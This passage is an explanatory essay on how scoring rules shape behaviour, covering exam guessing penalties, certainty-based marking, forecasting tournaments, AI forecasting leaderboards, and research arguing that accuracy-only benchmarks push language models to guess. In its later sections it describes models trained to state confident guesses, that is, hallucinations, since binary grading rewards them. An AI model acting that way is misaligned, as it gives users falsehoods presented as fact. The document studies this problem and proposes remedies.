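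Evidence from other exams is more mixed. Atwater and Saygin found that women skipped significantly more questions than men on Turkey's university admissions test, which penalizes wrong answers, but only in the quantitative tracks. Conde-Ruiz, Ganuza and García (2020) studied Spain's 2019 exam for medical residents and concluded that the women who might be led to answer more questions would probably not be among the top scorers.

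*Gender Differences in Academic Performance* (Funk and Perrone, 2016) is the clearest counterexample. Funk and Perrone ran a randomized experiment with more than 500 students in the final exam of a microeconomics course at a Spanish university. Each student's exam penalised wrong answers on some questions, chosen at random, and not on the rest. Women did better than men on both kinds of question, and their lead was larger on the questions with penalties. Risk aversion affected which questions students answered but not their overall scores.

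These results are compatible, because a student who knows little about a question loses few points on average by skipping it. Suppose two students each know the answers to 60 of 100 five-choice questions and can rule out one choice on each of the other 40. Under formula scoring, the one who guesses on those 40 expects 62.5 points and the one who skips them gets 60. If they can rule out two choices, the guesser expects 66.7 points, so the gap grows from 2.5 points to 6.7.

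Dropping the penalty closes the gap only if cautious students start guessing. If the student who can rule out one choice keeps leaving those 40 questions blank, the disadvantage grows from 2.5 points to 10. This is a real possibility, since the women in Iriberri and Rey-Biel's study left more blanks than the men even when blanks earned nothing. An exam board that drops the penalty should therefore tell all students to answer every question.

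### Letting students state how sure they are

An exam board can keep penalties but let students choose how much to risk. In elimination testing, students cross out the choices they believe are wrong, so they can earn credit for partial knowledge. *Elimination testing with adapted scoring reduces guessing and anxiety in multiple-choice assessments* (2018) found that students left fewer questions blank than under ordinary penalties, though their average grades did not rise.

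Certainty-based marking goes further by asking students how sure they are of each answer. The physiologist A. R. Gardner-Medwin introduced it at University College London (UCL) in 1994, mainly to improve medical students' study habits. Gardner-Medwin, in *Confidence-Based Marking*, a review of the first ten years or so, gives the marks for each of three levels of certainty. The last three columns of this table show what a student can expect to earn at each level:

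| Certainty level | Mark if right | Mark if wrong | Expected mark at 60% sure | At 75% sure | At 90% sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | **0.60** | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 2 | −2 | 0.40 | **1.00** | 1.60 |
| 3 | 3 | −6 | −0.60 | 0.75 | **2.10** |

For a student with a chance *c* of being right, the expected marks at levels 1, 2 and 3 are *c*, 4*c* − 2 and 9*c* − 6. Level 1 is best when *c* is below 67 percent, level 2 between 67 and 80 percent, and level 3 above 80 percent. Students do best by reporting their certainty honestly, so the table works like a proper scoring rule, except that it reveals only the range in which *c* falls. Because a wrong answer at level 1 loses no marks, even very cautious students have no reason to leave a question blank.

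The levels have numbers because words such as "sure" mean different things to different people, as Kent found with "serious possibility". Moodle, a widely used online teaching platform, offers the same marks (*Using certainty-based marking*).

Small changes to the table can make it reward students for overstating their confidence. Gardner-Medwin describes a similar scheme that awards 1, 2 or 3 marks for right answers at the three levels and deducts the same number for wrong ones. The expected mark is then the level multiplied by (2c − 1), where c is the student's probability of being right. Anyone more than 50 percent sure should choose level 3, and anyone less sure should not answer. A student who is 60 percent sure expects 0.2 marks from choosing level 1 and 0.6 from choosing level 3.

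### How well calibrated the students were

UCL's students used certainty-based marking in practice exercises before they used it in exams, and received feedback on the share of answers they got right at each level of certainty. *Analysis of exams using certainty-based marking* (Gardner-Medwin, 2006) covers 17 medical exams, each with 250 to 300 true-or-false questions and more than 300 students. At each level, most students' share of correct answers fell within the range for which that level was the best choice.

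Where a student's stated confidence did not match their actual results, the analysis moved the answers to the confidence level that did, which raised scores by an average of 1.2 percent. The correction for overconfidence exceeded 2 percent on only 3.1 percent of papers, and the correction for underconfidence did so on 18 percent. With these corrections, nobody could blame a failing mark on poor calibration alone.

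These figures show how well calibrated practised students were, not how much the marking improved their calibration. Gardner-Medwin writes that students rarely stayed overconfident after a few negative marks, but this is a teaching observation, not a controlled comparison. The stakes also affected behaviour. A group of 331 students gave level 3 answers more cautiously in end-of-year exams than in voluntary exercises.

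The same data showed no significant difference between the 190 women and 141 men in how often they were right at each confidence level. Practice may explain this, and Gardner-Medwin accepts that groups could differ when they first use the system. An experiment by Harrison, Ross and Swarthout (2021) suggests that asking for confidence can change how men and women compare. PsyPost reports that when participants could spread tokens across the possible answers to a puzzle instead of choosing one, women outperformed men because they distributed their tokens more effectively. In a test of financial literacy, the usual gap between men and women almost disappeared.

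Certainty-based marks also measured knowledge a little more reliably. Across the 17 exams, students' certainty-based marks on half the questions had a correlation of 0.859 with their marks on the other half, compared with 0.814 for the number of correct answers. Part of that gain could arise because some students are consistently better at judging their certainty. But certainty-based marks on one half also predicted the number of correct answers on the other half slightly better than the number of correct answers on the first half did, with a correlation of 0.829 compared with 0.814. This small improvement supports the claim that the marks contain extra information about what students know.

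Two-thirds of students in an early evaluation called the system useful or very useful, yet few teachers elsewhere adopted it. The marks can be discouraging. Gardner-Medwin (2013) explains in *Optimisation of certainty-based assessment scores* that a student with 80 percent of answers right typically earns only about half of the maximum. He proposes starting from the percentage of correct answers and adding a small bonus or deduction for how well students identified their uncertain answers. In the 17 exams, this raised the correlation between the two halves from 0.80 to 0.86, though on a slightly different measure, and kept scores close to the percentage correct.

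Nearly all of this evidence comes from the system's inventor, working with students who had plenty of practice. It is good evidence that students can learn to use such a scheme, but weaker evidence that the results would hold in a national exam that many people take only once.

### Willingness to answer in AI models

AI models can also differ in how readily they answer, and on a test this can look like a difference in knowledge. Suppose two models take a 100-question test. Both have a 90 percent chance of being right on each of 50 questions and a 20 percent chance on each of the rest. Model A answers everything, while model B abstains whenever its chance of being right is below 50 percent.

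| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 55 | 45 |
| Wrong answers | 45 | 5 |
| Abstentions | 0 | 50 |
| Score with no error penalty | 55 | 45 |
| Score with an error penalty of 0.25 | 43.75 | 43.75 |
| Score with an error penalty of 1 | 10 | 40 |

The two models know the same amount, but either can score higher depending on the penalty for wrong answers. If an evaluator asked each model for an answer and a confidence level on every question, as UCL asked its students, the evaluator could see that their knowledge is equal and work out how each would score under any penalty.

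Unfairness to cautious test-takers matters less for models than for students. An exam board has good reason to ignore a student's attitude to risk, which is a personal trait and not part of the subject, but a developer can change how readily a model answers through training or instructions. Stating the penalty in the question, a proposal discussed in the next sections, would give every model the same information about when to abstain.

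Caution is also more valuable in a model than in a student taking the SAT, because people act on a model's answers, and model A would give them nine times as many wrong answers as model B. The College Board could encourage guessing without harming anyone, since nobody acts on a student's wrong guess about history. UCL's medical exams are a closer parallel, because a doctor who is confidently wrong can harm a patient.

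## Forecasting tournaments and AI forecasting leaderboards

Many forecasting tournaments reward only the top few places with prizes or reputation. This undermines even a proper score such as the Brier score, because a forecaster who wants to finish first may do better by reporting more extreme probabilities than they believe. In an exam with certainty-based marking, by contrast, a student's marks don't depend on how well the other students do.

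### How a prize for first place rewards exaggeration

Suppose two contestants forecast the same event, and the one with the smaller squared error wins a prize. Anna believes the chance is 70 percent and expects her rival to say 80 percent. If she says 70 percent, she wins only if the event doesn't happen, whereas she wins with 81 percent if it does.

| Anna's stated probability | Expected squared error | Chance of winning |
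|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.210 | 30% |
| 81% | 0.222 | 70% |
| 100% | 0.300 | 70% |

Saying 81 makes her expected score slightly worse but more than doubles her chance of the prize. Saying 100 gives her the same chance and also protects her if the rival is exaggerating.

Exaggerating can also improve a contestant's chance of winning in a large field. Suppose that 300 people forecast 100 unrelated events, each with a 70 percent chance, and everyone honestly says 70. They all tie, and if the organizers draw lots, each has a 1 in 300 chance of winning. A contestant who instead says 71 every time beats all the others if at least 71 of the events happen, and the chance of that is 46 percent. But the others can make the same calculation, and if they do, 71 is no longer extreme enough to beat them.

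Lichtendahl and Winkler (2007), in *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters*, analyzed forecasters who care about both their score and beating a rival. They found that such forecasters should typically report probabilities closer to 0 or 100 percent than the ones they believe.

Some contestants do plan this way. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) quotes Andrew Landgraf, who won a 2017 contest to predict college basketball games on Kaggle, a platform for machine learning competitions. Landgraf modeled both the games and his competitors' likely submissions, then searched for the entry with the best chance of finishing in the top five.

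### Why the best forecaster may not win

Even if everyone is honest, first place can be a poor guide to skill. Aldous (2019), in *A Prediction Tournament Paradox*, simulated tournaments with 300 contestants and 100 questions, whose true probabilities ranged from 5 to 95 percent. The best contestant knew these probabilities exactly. The others had progressively larger errors, typically 30 percentage points for the least accurate. The winner most often ranked around 100th in accuracy, and the few most accurate contestants never won.

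The result is surprising because accuracy did help in a contest between two people. A contestant whose typical error was 5 points smaller than a rival's had about a 75 percent chance of getting the better score. With 300 contestants, however, the few most accurate made nearly the same forecasts and got nearly the same scores. Many others made moderate errors, and by luck a few of them erred mostly in the direction of what happened.

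A simpler case shows how little luck they needed. If all 100 events have a 50 percent chance, a perfect forecaster has a total squared error of exactly 25. Someone who says 40 or 60 percent at random expects a total of 26, with a standard deviation of about 1, giving them about a 15 percent chance of beating the perfect forecaster. With many such contestants, at least one very likely will.

The paradox arises only when the best forecasters are extremely good. When Aldous gave even the best contestant a typical error of 10 or 15 points, more accurate contestants were again more likely to win, though less reliably than one might expect. He also assumed that contestants' errors were independent. Real forecasters often read the same evidence and make the same mistakes, so fewer of them have a separate chance of getting lucky. The superforecasters in the IARPA tournament kept their lead in a second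 season, which is better evidence of skill than one high finish.

### What it costs to restore honest forecasts

An organizer can avoid the problem by paying every forecaster according to a proper score. Witkowski and colleagues point out that the organizer then has to make many small payments and loses the publicity of one large prize.

A decision maker could also let contestants exaggerate, then correct their forecasts afterward. Lichtendahl and Winkler show how to revise the reported probabilities, but in practice the decision maker would have to guess how much each contestant cared about winning. Witkowski and colleagues cite a model in which exaggeration helps, making a simple average of the forecasts more accurate than it would be if contestants reported honestly. They add that better ways of combining forecasts consistently outperform simple averages and can make use of honest reports.

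For a single prize, Witkowski and colleagues proved that no contest with a fixed rule for choosing the winner can always make honesty strictly the best choice. They therefore use a lottery. With *n* contestants and one question, each contestant's chance of winning is:

1/n + (1/n) × (own score − average score of the others)

Here a score is 1 minus the squared error, so higher is better. The method adapts the idea of paying forecasters according to how far they beat the others' average, from *Elicitation of Probabilities Using Competitive Scoring Rules* (Kilgour and Gerchak, 2004). Contestants can't change the others' scores, so they maximize their chance of winning by maximizing their own expected score, which they do by reporting their beliefs honestly. Given her own beliefs, Anna now has a 50.5 percent chance of winning if she says 70, 49.9 percent if she says 81, and 46 percent if she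 says 100.

The drawback is that skill barely affects who wins. Anna's honest forecast gives her only half a point more than a coin toss. With *n* contestants, the best forecaster's chance of winning cannot exceed 2/n, or 0.7 percent in a field of 300, however many questions there are.

Witkowski and colleagues therefore propose holding a separate lottery for each question and giving the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. As the number of unrelated questions grows, the most accurate forecaster becomes almost certain to win the prize, but this can take thousands of questions. If two contestants have expected Brier scores of 0.15 and 0.17, the better one wins each lottery 51 percent of the time and needs nearly 7,000 questions for a 95 percent chance of winning the prize. With 300 contestants and 100 questions, even the best forecaster would win less than one lottery on average, so luck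 would largely decide the result.

This version guarantees honesty only if contestants also believe that the questions are unrelated. Neither version can use the logarithmic score, because its penalties have no upper limit. These drawbacks may explain why organizers usually accept some exaggeration and rank people by total score.

### How AI forecasting leaderboards work

AI developers now compete on public forecasting leaderboards, where a high rank brings publicity and sometimes money. These leaderboards mostly ask about events that haven't happened yet, so that models can't have memorized the outcomes. Earlier tests used questions with known answers, and those questions became less useful as newer models were trained on text written after the events.

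The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, a leaderboard that scores entrants with the Brier score. According to Epoch AI, which republishes the results, the system collects new questions and outcomes every night. "Market" questions come from prediction platforms and often concern one-off events, while "dataset" questions come from templates applied to sources such as stock prices and economic statistics. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, published in July 2026, entrants can use search tools and combine several models. They appear on a preliminary leaderboard once at least 225 of their dataset questions have resolved, usually after about ten days, and on the main one after 50 days.

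The forecasting platform Metaculus runs FutureEval, a series that includes tournaments for bots, a comparison with professional forecasters, and a ranking of AI models that all receive the same prompt. Metaculus' *FutureEval* lists total prize money of $175,000 a year. The series' main measure, the peer score, is based on the logarithmic score and compares the probability a forecaster assigned to the actual outcome with the probabilities other forecasters assigned to it. On a yes-or-no question, a forecaster who assigned about 61 percent to the actual outcome would score 20 points against a single rival who assigned it 50 percent.

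*LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025) introduced **Prophet Arena**, a benchmark that also uses future events. According to the University of Chicago, it has a live leaderboard that updates as events resolve, and it shows the sources and reasoning behind each model's forecasts.

How a tournament scores skipped questions can change its rankings. In the spring 2026 tournament, Metaculus ranked entrants by the sum of their peer scores, so a skipped question added nothing. This encouraged bots to answer more questions and stopped them from winning with a high average from a few lucky forecasts. One bot's average would have put it in the top five, but it finished 41st because it had answered only 51 of the 297 questions.

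The same rule affects the comparison with people. Metaculus reported that nine of its ten professionals beat every individual bot on the 99 questions that both groups received. But a bot called Preseen-Chestnut, which answered 71 of them, had a higher average score than six of the professionals. The "nine of ten" result therefore partly reflects how many questions each entrant answered. The bot's average is too uncertain to show that it was the better forecaster, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 11 to 35 points.

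### Current standings

In October 2025, the best model on ForecastBench had a Brier score of 0.101, compared with 0.081 for superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* then projected that models would catch up in late 2026. By July 2026, the institute judged that several systems had probably caught up.

The leading system came from Cassi AI. If it were exactly as accurate as the superforecasters, a gap at least as large as the one observed would arise by chance 41 percent of the time. For the entries from xAI and Google DeepMind, the figure was 14 to 16 percent, so the evidence that they had caught up was weaker. Cassi's system was also the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters on market questions.

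FutureEval shows a similar change. The table compares a team of leading bots with a team of ten professionals, and a negative score means the professionals did better.

| Tournament | Bot team's average score against professionals | Statistically clear win for professionals? |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
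| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 | No |

*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports the latest result, in which the professionals led the bots by 0.26 points. Equally good teams would very often differ by at least that much, so this is a statistical tie, though it doesn't prove that the teams were equally good. In the spring, the 95 percent confidence interval ran from a professional lead of about 5 points to a bot lead of about 2.

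In the summer, four of the ten professionals individually finished above every bot. Combining bot forecasts helped only when the bots were good. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.1 against the professionals, far worse than the top ten bots.

Bots have also done well against people in an open contest. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that on August 20, 2026, a bot led the summer Metaculus Cup and AI systems held five of the top ten places. De Neufville works with Preseen, an AI forecasting company whose system came third in the spring cup. In November, *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reported that AI forecasters now equal or beat top human performance in the cup.

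The strongest entrants are usually specialized systems. In the spring FutureEval tournament, the winning bot ran several kinds of search in parallel and combined repeated forecasts. Metaculus also entered 65 bots that used a standard prompt, and none reached the top ten. Metaculus instructed these bots to give extra weight to the status quo "since the world changes slowly most of the time", which resembles the advice about base rates that volunteers received in the IARPA tournament. General models such as ChatGPT and Claude are only about six months behind the specialized systems, according to Alexander.

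These overall scores combine calibration and resolution, so they don't show whether a system ranks low because it lacks information or only because its probabilities are too extreme. A leaderboard could distinguish these cases by publishing the calibration and resolution components of the Brier score separately.

### Leaked information, related questions and an old baseline

Entrants can't memorize the answers to questions about future events, but they can still copy other forecasters. Metaculus hid the professionals' forecasts from the bots for this reason. Copying is easier on ForecastBench's market questions, because each comes with a market price that already reflects many people's judgment. Most entrants have scored worse than the prices they were shown, and none has clearly beaten them. A good score on these questions therefore doesn't show that a system could forecast as well without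 a market to consult.

Related questions are harder to deal with. A single fall in the stock market can settle many questions about share prices at once, so a system that happened to be pessimistic that week would appear skilled on all of them. Witkowski and colleagues note that, in the extreme case, questions that always resolve the same way as each other are no more informative than a single question. Even if the average correlation between entrants' leads on any two questions is just 0.02, 225 questions are only as informative as about 41 unrelated ones.

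Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* reports that four Google DeepMind models ranked above the superforecasters on ForecastBench's preliminary leaderboard in March 2026, but only one still did in April, after more questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute replies that its own analysis suggests the preliminary rankings are robust. By July, 17 entries ranked above the superforecasters on that leaderboard, so the broader trend doesn't depend on those four models. The order of the top entries is less reliable, because when there are many entries, some are likely to rank high by luck, as in Aldous's tournaments.

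FutureEval limits this kind of luck when it compares bots with professionals. Metaculus chose the ten bots for its spring team by their results on questions the professionals didn't receive. It then compared the teams on the 99 questions both received, where a bot's earlier luck gave it no advantage.

ForecastBench's human baseline is a more serious weakness. The institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and uses a statistical adjustment to compare them with AI systems' predictions on different questions in 2026. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters "left the track two years ago". Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the outcome, but the institute itself says that the adjustment becomes less reliable over time. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for the fall of 2026. FutureEval doesn't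 have this problem, because its professionals and bots answer the same questions in the same season. It too found little difference between them.

Both leaderboards mainly use questions that resolve within months. Alexander notes that researchers still need to learn how well AI systems handle other kinds of questions, such as how an election result would change the chance of a stock market crash. Such forecasts are hard to score because, as with the Bank of England's scenarios, the condition may never occur.

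## Why accuracy leaderboards make language models guess

Forecasting leaderboards are unusual among AI tests because they require models to give probabilities. Most leaderboards rank models by accuracy, the share of questions they answer correctly. Kalai and colleagues, of OpenAI and Georgia Tech, argue that this practice helps explain why language models still hallucinate, or state plausible falsehoods as fact. A wrong answer and "I don't know" both score zero, so a model that guesses when unsure will usually outrank an equally knowledgeable model that admits ignorance.

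### Why guessing wins

In an OpenAI post about the work, Kalai and colleagues give the example of a model that doesn't know someone's birthday. A random date has a 1 in 365 chance of being right, while "I don't know" always scores zero. Over 1,000 such questions, a model that guesses will get about three right and 997 wrong. It will score slightly higher on accuracy than a model that always says "I don't know", because accuracy counts a wrong answer the same as no answer.

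Under binary grading, a correct answer earns 1 point and everything else earns 0. On any such test, abstaining never gives a model the best expected score, whatever the model believes about the answer. One of the finitely many plausible answers is correct, so at least one must have some chance of being right. Giving that answer earns more on average than the zero points for abstaining.

This proof does not depend on how the model works. Kalai and colleagues note that it also applies to models that search the web, because guessing still has a higher expected score than abstaining when the search fails.

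How much guessing raises a score depends on the type of question. A model that knows nothing about 20 of 100 four-choice questions can expect five extra points from blind guessing. On an open question, a blind guess earns almost nothing, but a model that has narrowed the answer to two or three candidates can expect to gain a lot by naming one.

### How popular benchmarks treat abstention

Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks in mid-2025 to see how common binary grading is. They took the tests used by two leaderboards, HELM Capabilities and the Open LLM Leaderboard, and added SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam, which have their own leaderboards.

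| Benchmark | What models do | Credit for abstaining |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA | Answer graduate-level multiple-choice questions | None |
| MMLU-Pro | Answer multiple-choice questions | None |
| IFEval | Write text that follows detailed instructions | None |
| Omni-MATH | Solve olympiad mathematics problems | None |
| WildBench | Respond to requests from real users | Partial |
| BBH | Complete 23 difficult tasks with short answers | None |
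| MATH (level 5) | Solve competition mathematics problems | None |
| MuSR | Answer questions that need several steps of reasoning | None |
| SWE-bench | Fix 2,294 reported software problems | None |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Answer 2,500 questions from dozens of fields | None |

Even WildBench, the exception, may reward guessing. It uses a language model to grade responses from 1 to 10. Its instructions give 3 or 4 to a response that doesn't meaningfully help the user, and 5 or 6 to a fair response with problems such as factual errors or hallucinations. The grader could therefore give a falsehood that looks helpful a higher score than "I don't know".

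Humanity's Last Exam also reports calibration error, the mismatch between models' stated confidence and their results, but accuracy is its main measure. Most models had calibration errors above 70 percent at the time. Kalai and colleagues point out that a low calibration error wouldn't rule out hallucination, because a model that was always wrong and always stated 0 percent confidence would be perfectly calibrated.

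*The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) finds that four older benchmarks (MMLU, HellaSwag, HumanEval and GSM8K) also give no credit for abstaining.

The survey supports the claim that the tests developers and journalists were most likely to look at in 2025 gave models almost no reason to abstain. It can't show what share of all AI tests grade this way, because the researchers looked at only ten benchmarks and chose them for their influence. HELM's wider collection, for example, includes a test of social bias on which "I don't know" is often the correct answer.

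### Where the false statements come from

Binary grading may explain why hallucinations persist, but Kalai and colleagues trace their origin to pretraining, in which a model learns to imitate a huge body of text. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern, so a model can't work out the ones missing from the text. Alan Turing devised a method that uses the share of facts appearing exactly once to estimate how many are missing. If 20 percent of birthday facts appear only once, a model fresh from pretraining should give false birthdays at least about 20 percent of the time. This holds even if the text contains no errors, but it assumes that the model is calibrated in a weak sense, which pretraining tends to ensure. A model can break that assumption and avoid the errors by saying "I don't know" more often than its training text does, so later training could in principle remove them.

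### How a score could shape a model

Scores can influence that later training directly. In reinforcement learning, developers have a model attempt many questions and adjust it toward the responses that earned the most reward. According to *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025), the standard reward for short factual questions is one for a correct answer and zero for a wrong answer or an expression of uncertainty. Accuracy leaderboards use the same rule. A model trained on this rule learns to guess for much the same reason that weather models trained on squared error learned to blur storms.

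Scores can also influence which model a developer releases. Suppose a company trains eight versions of a model that know the same things and differ only in how readily they answer. If it releases the version with the highest accuracy, it will probably release the one that guesses most, even if nobody at the company wanted that. The same thing happens when a company uses accuracy to choose between training datasets or methods. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* likewise describes benchmarks as a form of selection among model releases.

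### What is proved and what is inferred

The proof identifies the best response to a scoring rule. It doesn't show that any particular model guesses because of leaderboards, or that any developer chose a model because it guessed. Santosh Vempala, presenting the work of Kalai and colleagues in December 2025, called it "entirely theoretical". People also don't always act on an incentive. Finley kept issuing tornado warnings in 1884, although he would have had a higher percent correct if he had issued none.

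Experiments support the link between training rewards and guessing. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* trained a model with full reward for expressing uncertainty as well as for correct answers. The model abstained on 55 percent of the questions in one factual test, and its accuracy on the questions it did answer rose from 22 to 40 percent. Random abstention would have left that accuracy at about 22 percent. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) also found that changing the reward for abstention shifted the balance between accuracy and wrong answers.

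OpenAI's figures for GPT-4, which Kalai and colleagues reprint, show that the model's probabilities on multiple-choice questions were well calibrated after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning. We would expect this if the later training rewarded confident guesses. But reinforcement learning serves many purposes, so the change can't be attributed to binary grading alone.

The link between leaderboards and developers' decisions is mostly inferred. Kalai and colleagues write that accuracy scoreboards motivate developers to build models that guess. They also show that Google and OpenAI have published their models' results on several of the surveyed benchmarks, so the companies evidently care about these scores. But neither the claim nor the published results show that a company rejected a more cautious model because it would have ranked lower. Better evidence would be a record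 of which versions a developer considered and why it chose one.

Developers also have more freedom than the argument may suggest, because leaderboards don't set the rewards companies use in training. A model can rank lower for abstaining, but OpenAI, which employs three of the paper's four authors, could still reward abstention.

### Two models with almost the same accuracy

OpenAI has released a model that abstained far more than an earlier one on SimpleQA and had slightly lower accuracy. SimpleQA is a set of short factual questions introduced in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024). Its graders mark each response as correct, incorrect or not attempted, and an ideal model would not attempt a question when it isn't confident of the answer.

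Kalai and colleagues compare two OpenAI models from 2025, both of which newer models have since replaced. The last four rows of this table apply different error penalties to their results:

| Per 100 questions | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 22 | 24 |
| Wrong | 26 | 75 |
| Abstained | 52 | 1 |
| Score with no error penalty | 22 | 24 |
| Score with a penalty of 1 | −4 | −51 |
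| Score with a penalty of 3 | −56 | −201 |
| Score with a penalty of 9 | −212 | −651 |

The older o4-mini leads the newer model by two percentage points on accuracy but gives almost three times as many wrong answers. Deducting even one-twentieth of a correct answer's credit for each wrong answer would reverse the ranking.

With a penalty of 1 or more, both models score below zero, so a program that replied "I don't know" to every question would beat them by scoring zero. Such a program wouldn't necessarily be more useful. The table applies the penalties to answers the models had already given, so neither model could become more cautious in response.

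The two models also differ in ways other than caution, so the comparison can't show how much of the gap comes from willingness to answer. A tester can isolate that effect by changing the instructions and keeping the model the same. *Reproducing the experiments for the paper "Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivises hallucinations"*, the notes accompanying code for a later version of the paper, describes such an experiment. Four leading models answer all 4,326 SimpleQA questions under different instructions about abstaining, and a language model grades the answers using SimpleQA's grading instructions.

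Another approach is to filter a model's answers. Kalai and colleagues note that inconsistent answers to related questions can reveal hallucinations, so a developer could ask a model each question twice and replace the answer with "I don't know" if the two replies disagree. Suppose that, on a 100-question test, this check withholds 8 of a model's 60 right answers and 25 of its 40 wrong ones. Its accuracy falls from 60 to 52 percent, but its score rises from 20 to 37 if each wrong answer loses one point, and from −60 to 7 if each loses three.

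A filter that only withholds answers can never raise accuracy, however good it is at spotting errors. If it withholds even one correct answer, it lowers accuracy. A developer who judges improvements by accuracy would therefore have no reason to keep it.

### Open rubrics

Kalai and colleagues propose adding a penalty for wrong answers to existing benchmarks and telling the model how large it is. Each question would include an instruction to answer only if the model is more than, for example, 75 percent confident, and would list the points for a correct answer, a wrong answer and "I don't know". A question that states its scoring this way is called an open rubric. The penalty is calculated from the confidence threshold with the formula given earlier. (The 2025 paper gives a penalty of 2 for 75 percent, but its formula gives 3.) A threshold of zero restores ordinary grading, and the model is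 then told to make its best guess.

Researchers had scored models with error penalties before, but mostly without telling the models. A hidden penalty forces a developer to guess how cautious a model should be. The example of two equally knowledgeable models from the discussion of exams shows the difficulty. Each has a 90 percent chance of being right on 50 questions and a 20 percent chance on another 50. The table adds a third model that knows the same amount but adjusts to the stated threshold:

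| How the model decides | No penalty | Penalty of 1 | Penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers | 55 | 10 | −80 |
| Abstains when less than 50% sure | 45 | 40 | 30 |
| Follows the stated threshold | 55 | 40 | 30 |

If the penalty is hidden, the developer has to choose between the first two policies without knowing which column applies. A leaderboard would then partly reward developers for guessing its designers' preferences. With an open rubric, the third policy does at least as well as the others in every column, so developers don't have to agree on the right level of caution. Kalai and colleagues think that the thresholds could be somewhat arbitrary or random, as long as they appear in the questions.

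They call the third policy behavioral calibration. An evaluator can check for it by comparing a model's accuracy and error rates at different thresholds, without asking the model to state a probability. This also avoids a problem with long answers, which a model can word in so many ways that the probability of any exact wording reveals little about whether the content is right.

Kalai and colleagues also propose adding the penalties to the main benchmarks. They argue that the many separate hallucination tests researchers have already built can't outweigh the much larger number of tests that reward guessing. On SWE-bench, for example, a model could decline to submit a software fix when its confidence was low, and would lose points for submitting one that failed.

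Exam boards that penalized wrong answers published their rules, and students still differed in how they responded. A model is easier to adjust than a student, but publishing the scoring rules only makes the best policy clear and doesn't ensure that a model can follow it.

### Objections to open rubrics

Chatbot users seldom say how sure they want an answer to be, so a model could do well on tests that state a penalty for errors and still guess freely when nobody mentions one. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that the ideal penalty would reflect the likely harm from an error, which varies with the problem, the application and the users, but they consider it impractical to build that into a general benchmark.

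Users don't have to state the threshold, because the proposal allows the instruction to go in the system message, which a company writes once for its whole product. A company selling a medical assistant could ask for 95 percent confidence, and one selling a brainstorming tool could ask for much less. This works less well for a general chatbot, because somebody still has to choose a default. According to Kalai and colleagues, OpenAI's published guidelines state that it is better for a model to express uncertainty than to give confident information that may be wrong, but that preference doesn't determine how sure a model should be before it answers. An evaluator could test the default by leaving the threshold out of some questions, but this would hide the penalty on those questions again.

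Open rubrics also have only three outcomes: correct, wrong or abstained. Suppose a model replies, "I'm not certain, but I would guess 1987." If the grader treats this as an answer, the model loses as many points for a wrong guess as for a wrong statement of fact. If the grader treats it as an abstention, the model gets no credit for being right. The categories don't reflect how wrong an answer is, so a single false date in a long biography could count as heavily as a completely invented life. None of them fits a vaguer reply such as "sometime in autumn" or a question back to the user.

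Kalai and colleagues accept this criticism and call their own categories a "false trichotomy", but defend them as better than just right and wrong, which leave no room for "I don't know". They also doubt that stating probabilities always suits conversation, since few people would want to hear that a model is 1/365 certain of a birthday.

An evaluator can recover some of the lost information by repeating each question with different confidence thresholds. If a model answers at 50 and 75 percent but abstains at 90 percent, its confidence presumably lies between 75 and 90 percent. This gives about as much detail as the three certainty levels that University College London used in its medical exams, though the evaluator has to run the test several times.

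A more basic concern is that a model could learn to abstain more often when the number in the instruction is higher, without being able to tell which of its answers are wrong. Counting abstentions wouldn't reveal this, but measuring accuracy on the answered questions would. If a model is right on 60 percent of questions and abstains at random on half of them, it will still be right on about 60 percent of the rest. To meet a 75 percent threshold, it has to withhold mostly wrong answers.

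Wu and colleagues tried early on to train a model to follow stated thresholds, but failed. He, He and colleagues (2026) succeeded in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, where both abstentions and accuracy on answered questions rose with the threshold.

### The claim that models cannot know when to abstain

Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025), in *Incentives or Ontology?*, reject this explanation. They argue that hallucination comes from the transformer, the design underlying most language models, and that no change in incentives can remove it. In their view, a transformer continues text plausibly but has no access to the world the text describes. Its probabilities reflect how often words occur together, so a low probability means a phrase is unusual, not that the model has recognized its own ignorance. Where the training text is sparse, the model fills the gap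 with something that sounds right.

The Licensing Oracle paper concludes that a model can abstain reliably only with outside help. The oracle compares each factual claim with a structured store of knowledge and blocks any claim that fails the check. The paper reports that, in its tests, the oracle prevented all false answers and never made the model abstain when it shouldn't have.

A language model's probabilities can contain information about its errors, even though the model doesn't need a concept of truth to produce fluent text. A weather forecaster can give useful probabilities without fully understanding the atmosphere, provided that rain is more common after the higher ones. The same test applies to a language model. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) grouped GPT-4o's answers by confidence, measured by the model's own probabilities after a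 statistical adjustment. Error rates fell steadily as confidence rose, with a correlation of −0.97 across the groups. Confidence was also the best predictor of whether GPT-4o would abstain when it had the option. The model was equally likely to answer or abstain at a confidence of about 77 percent, although nobody had given it a threshold.

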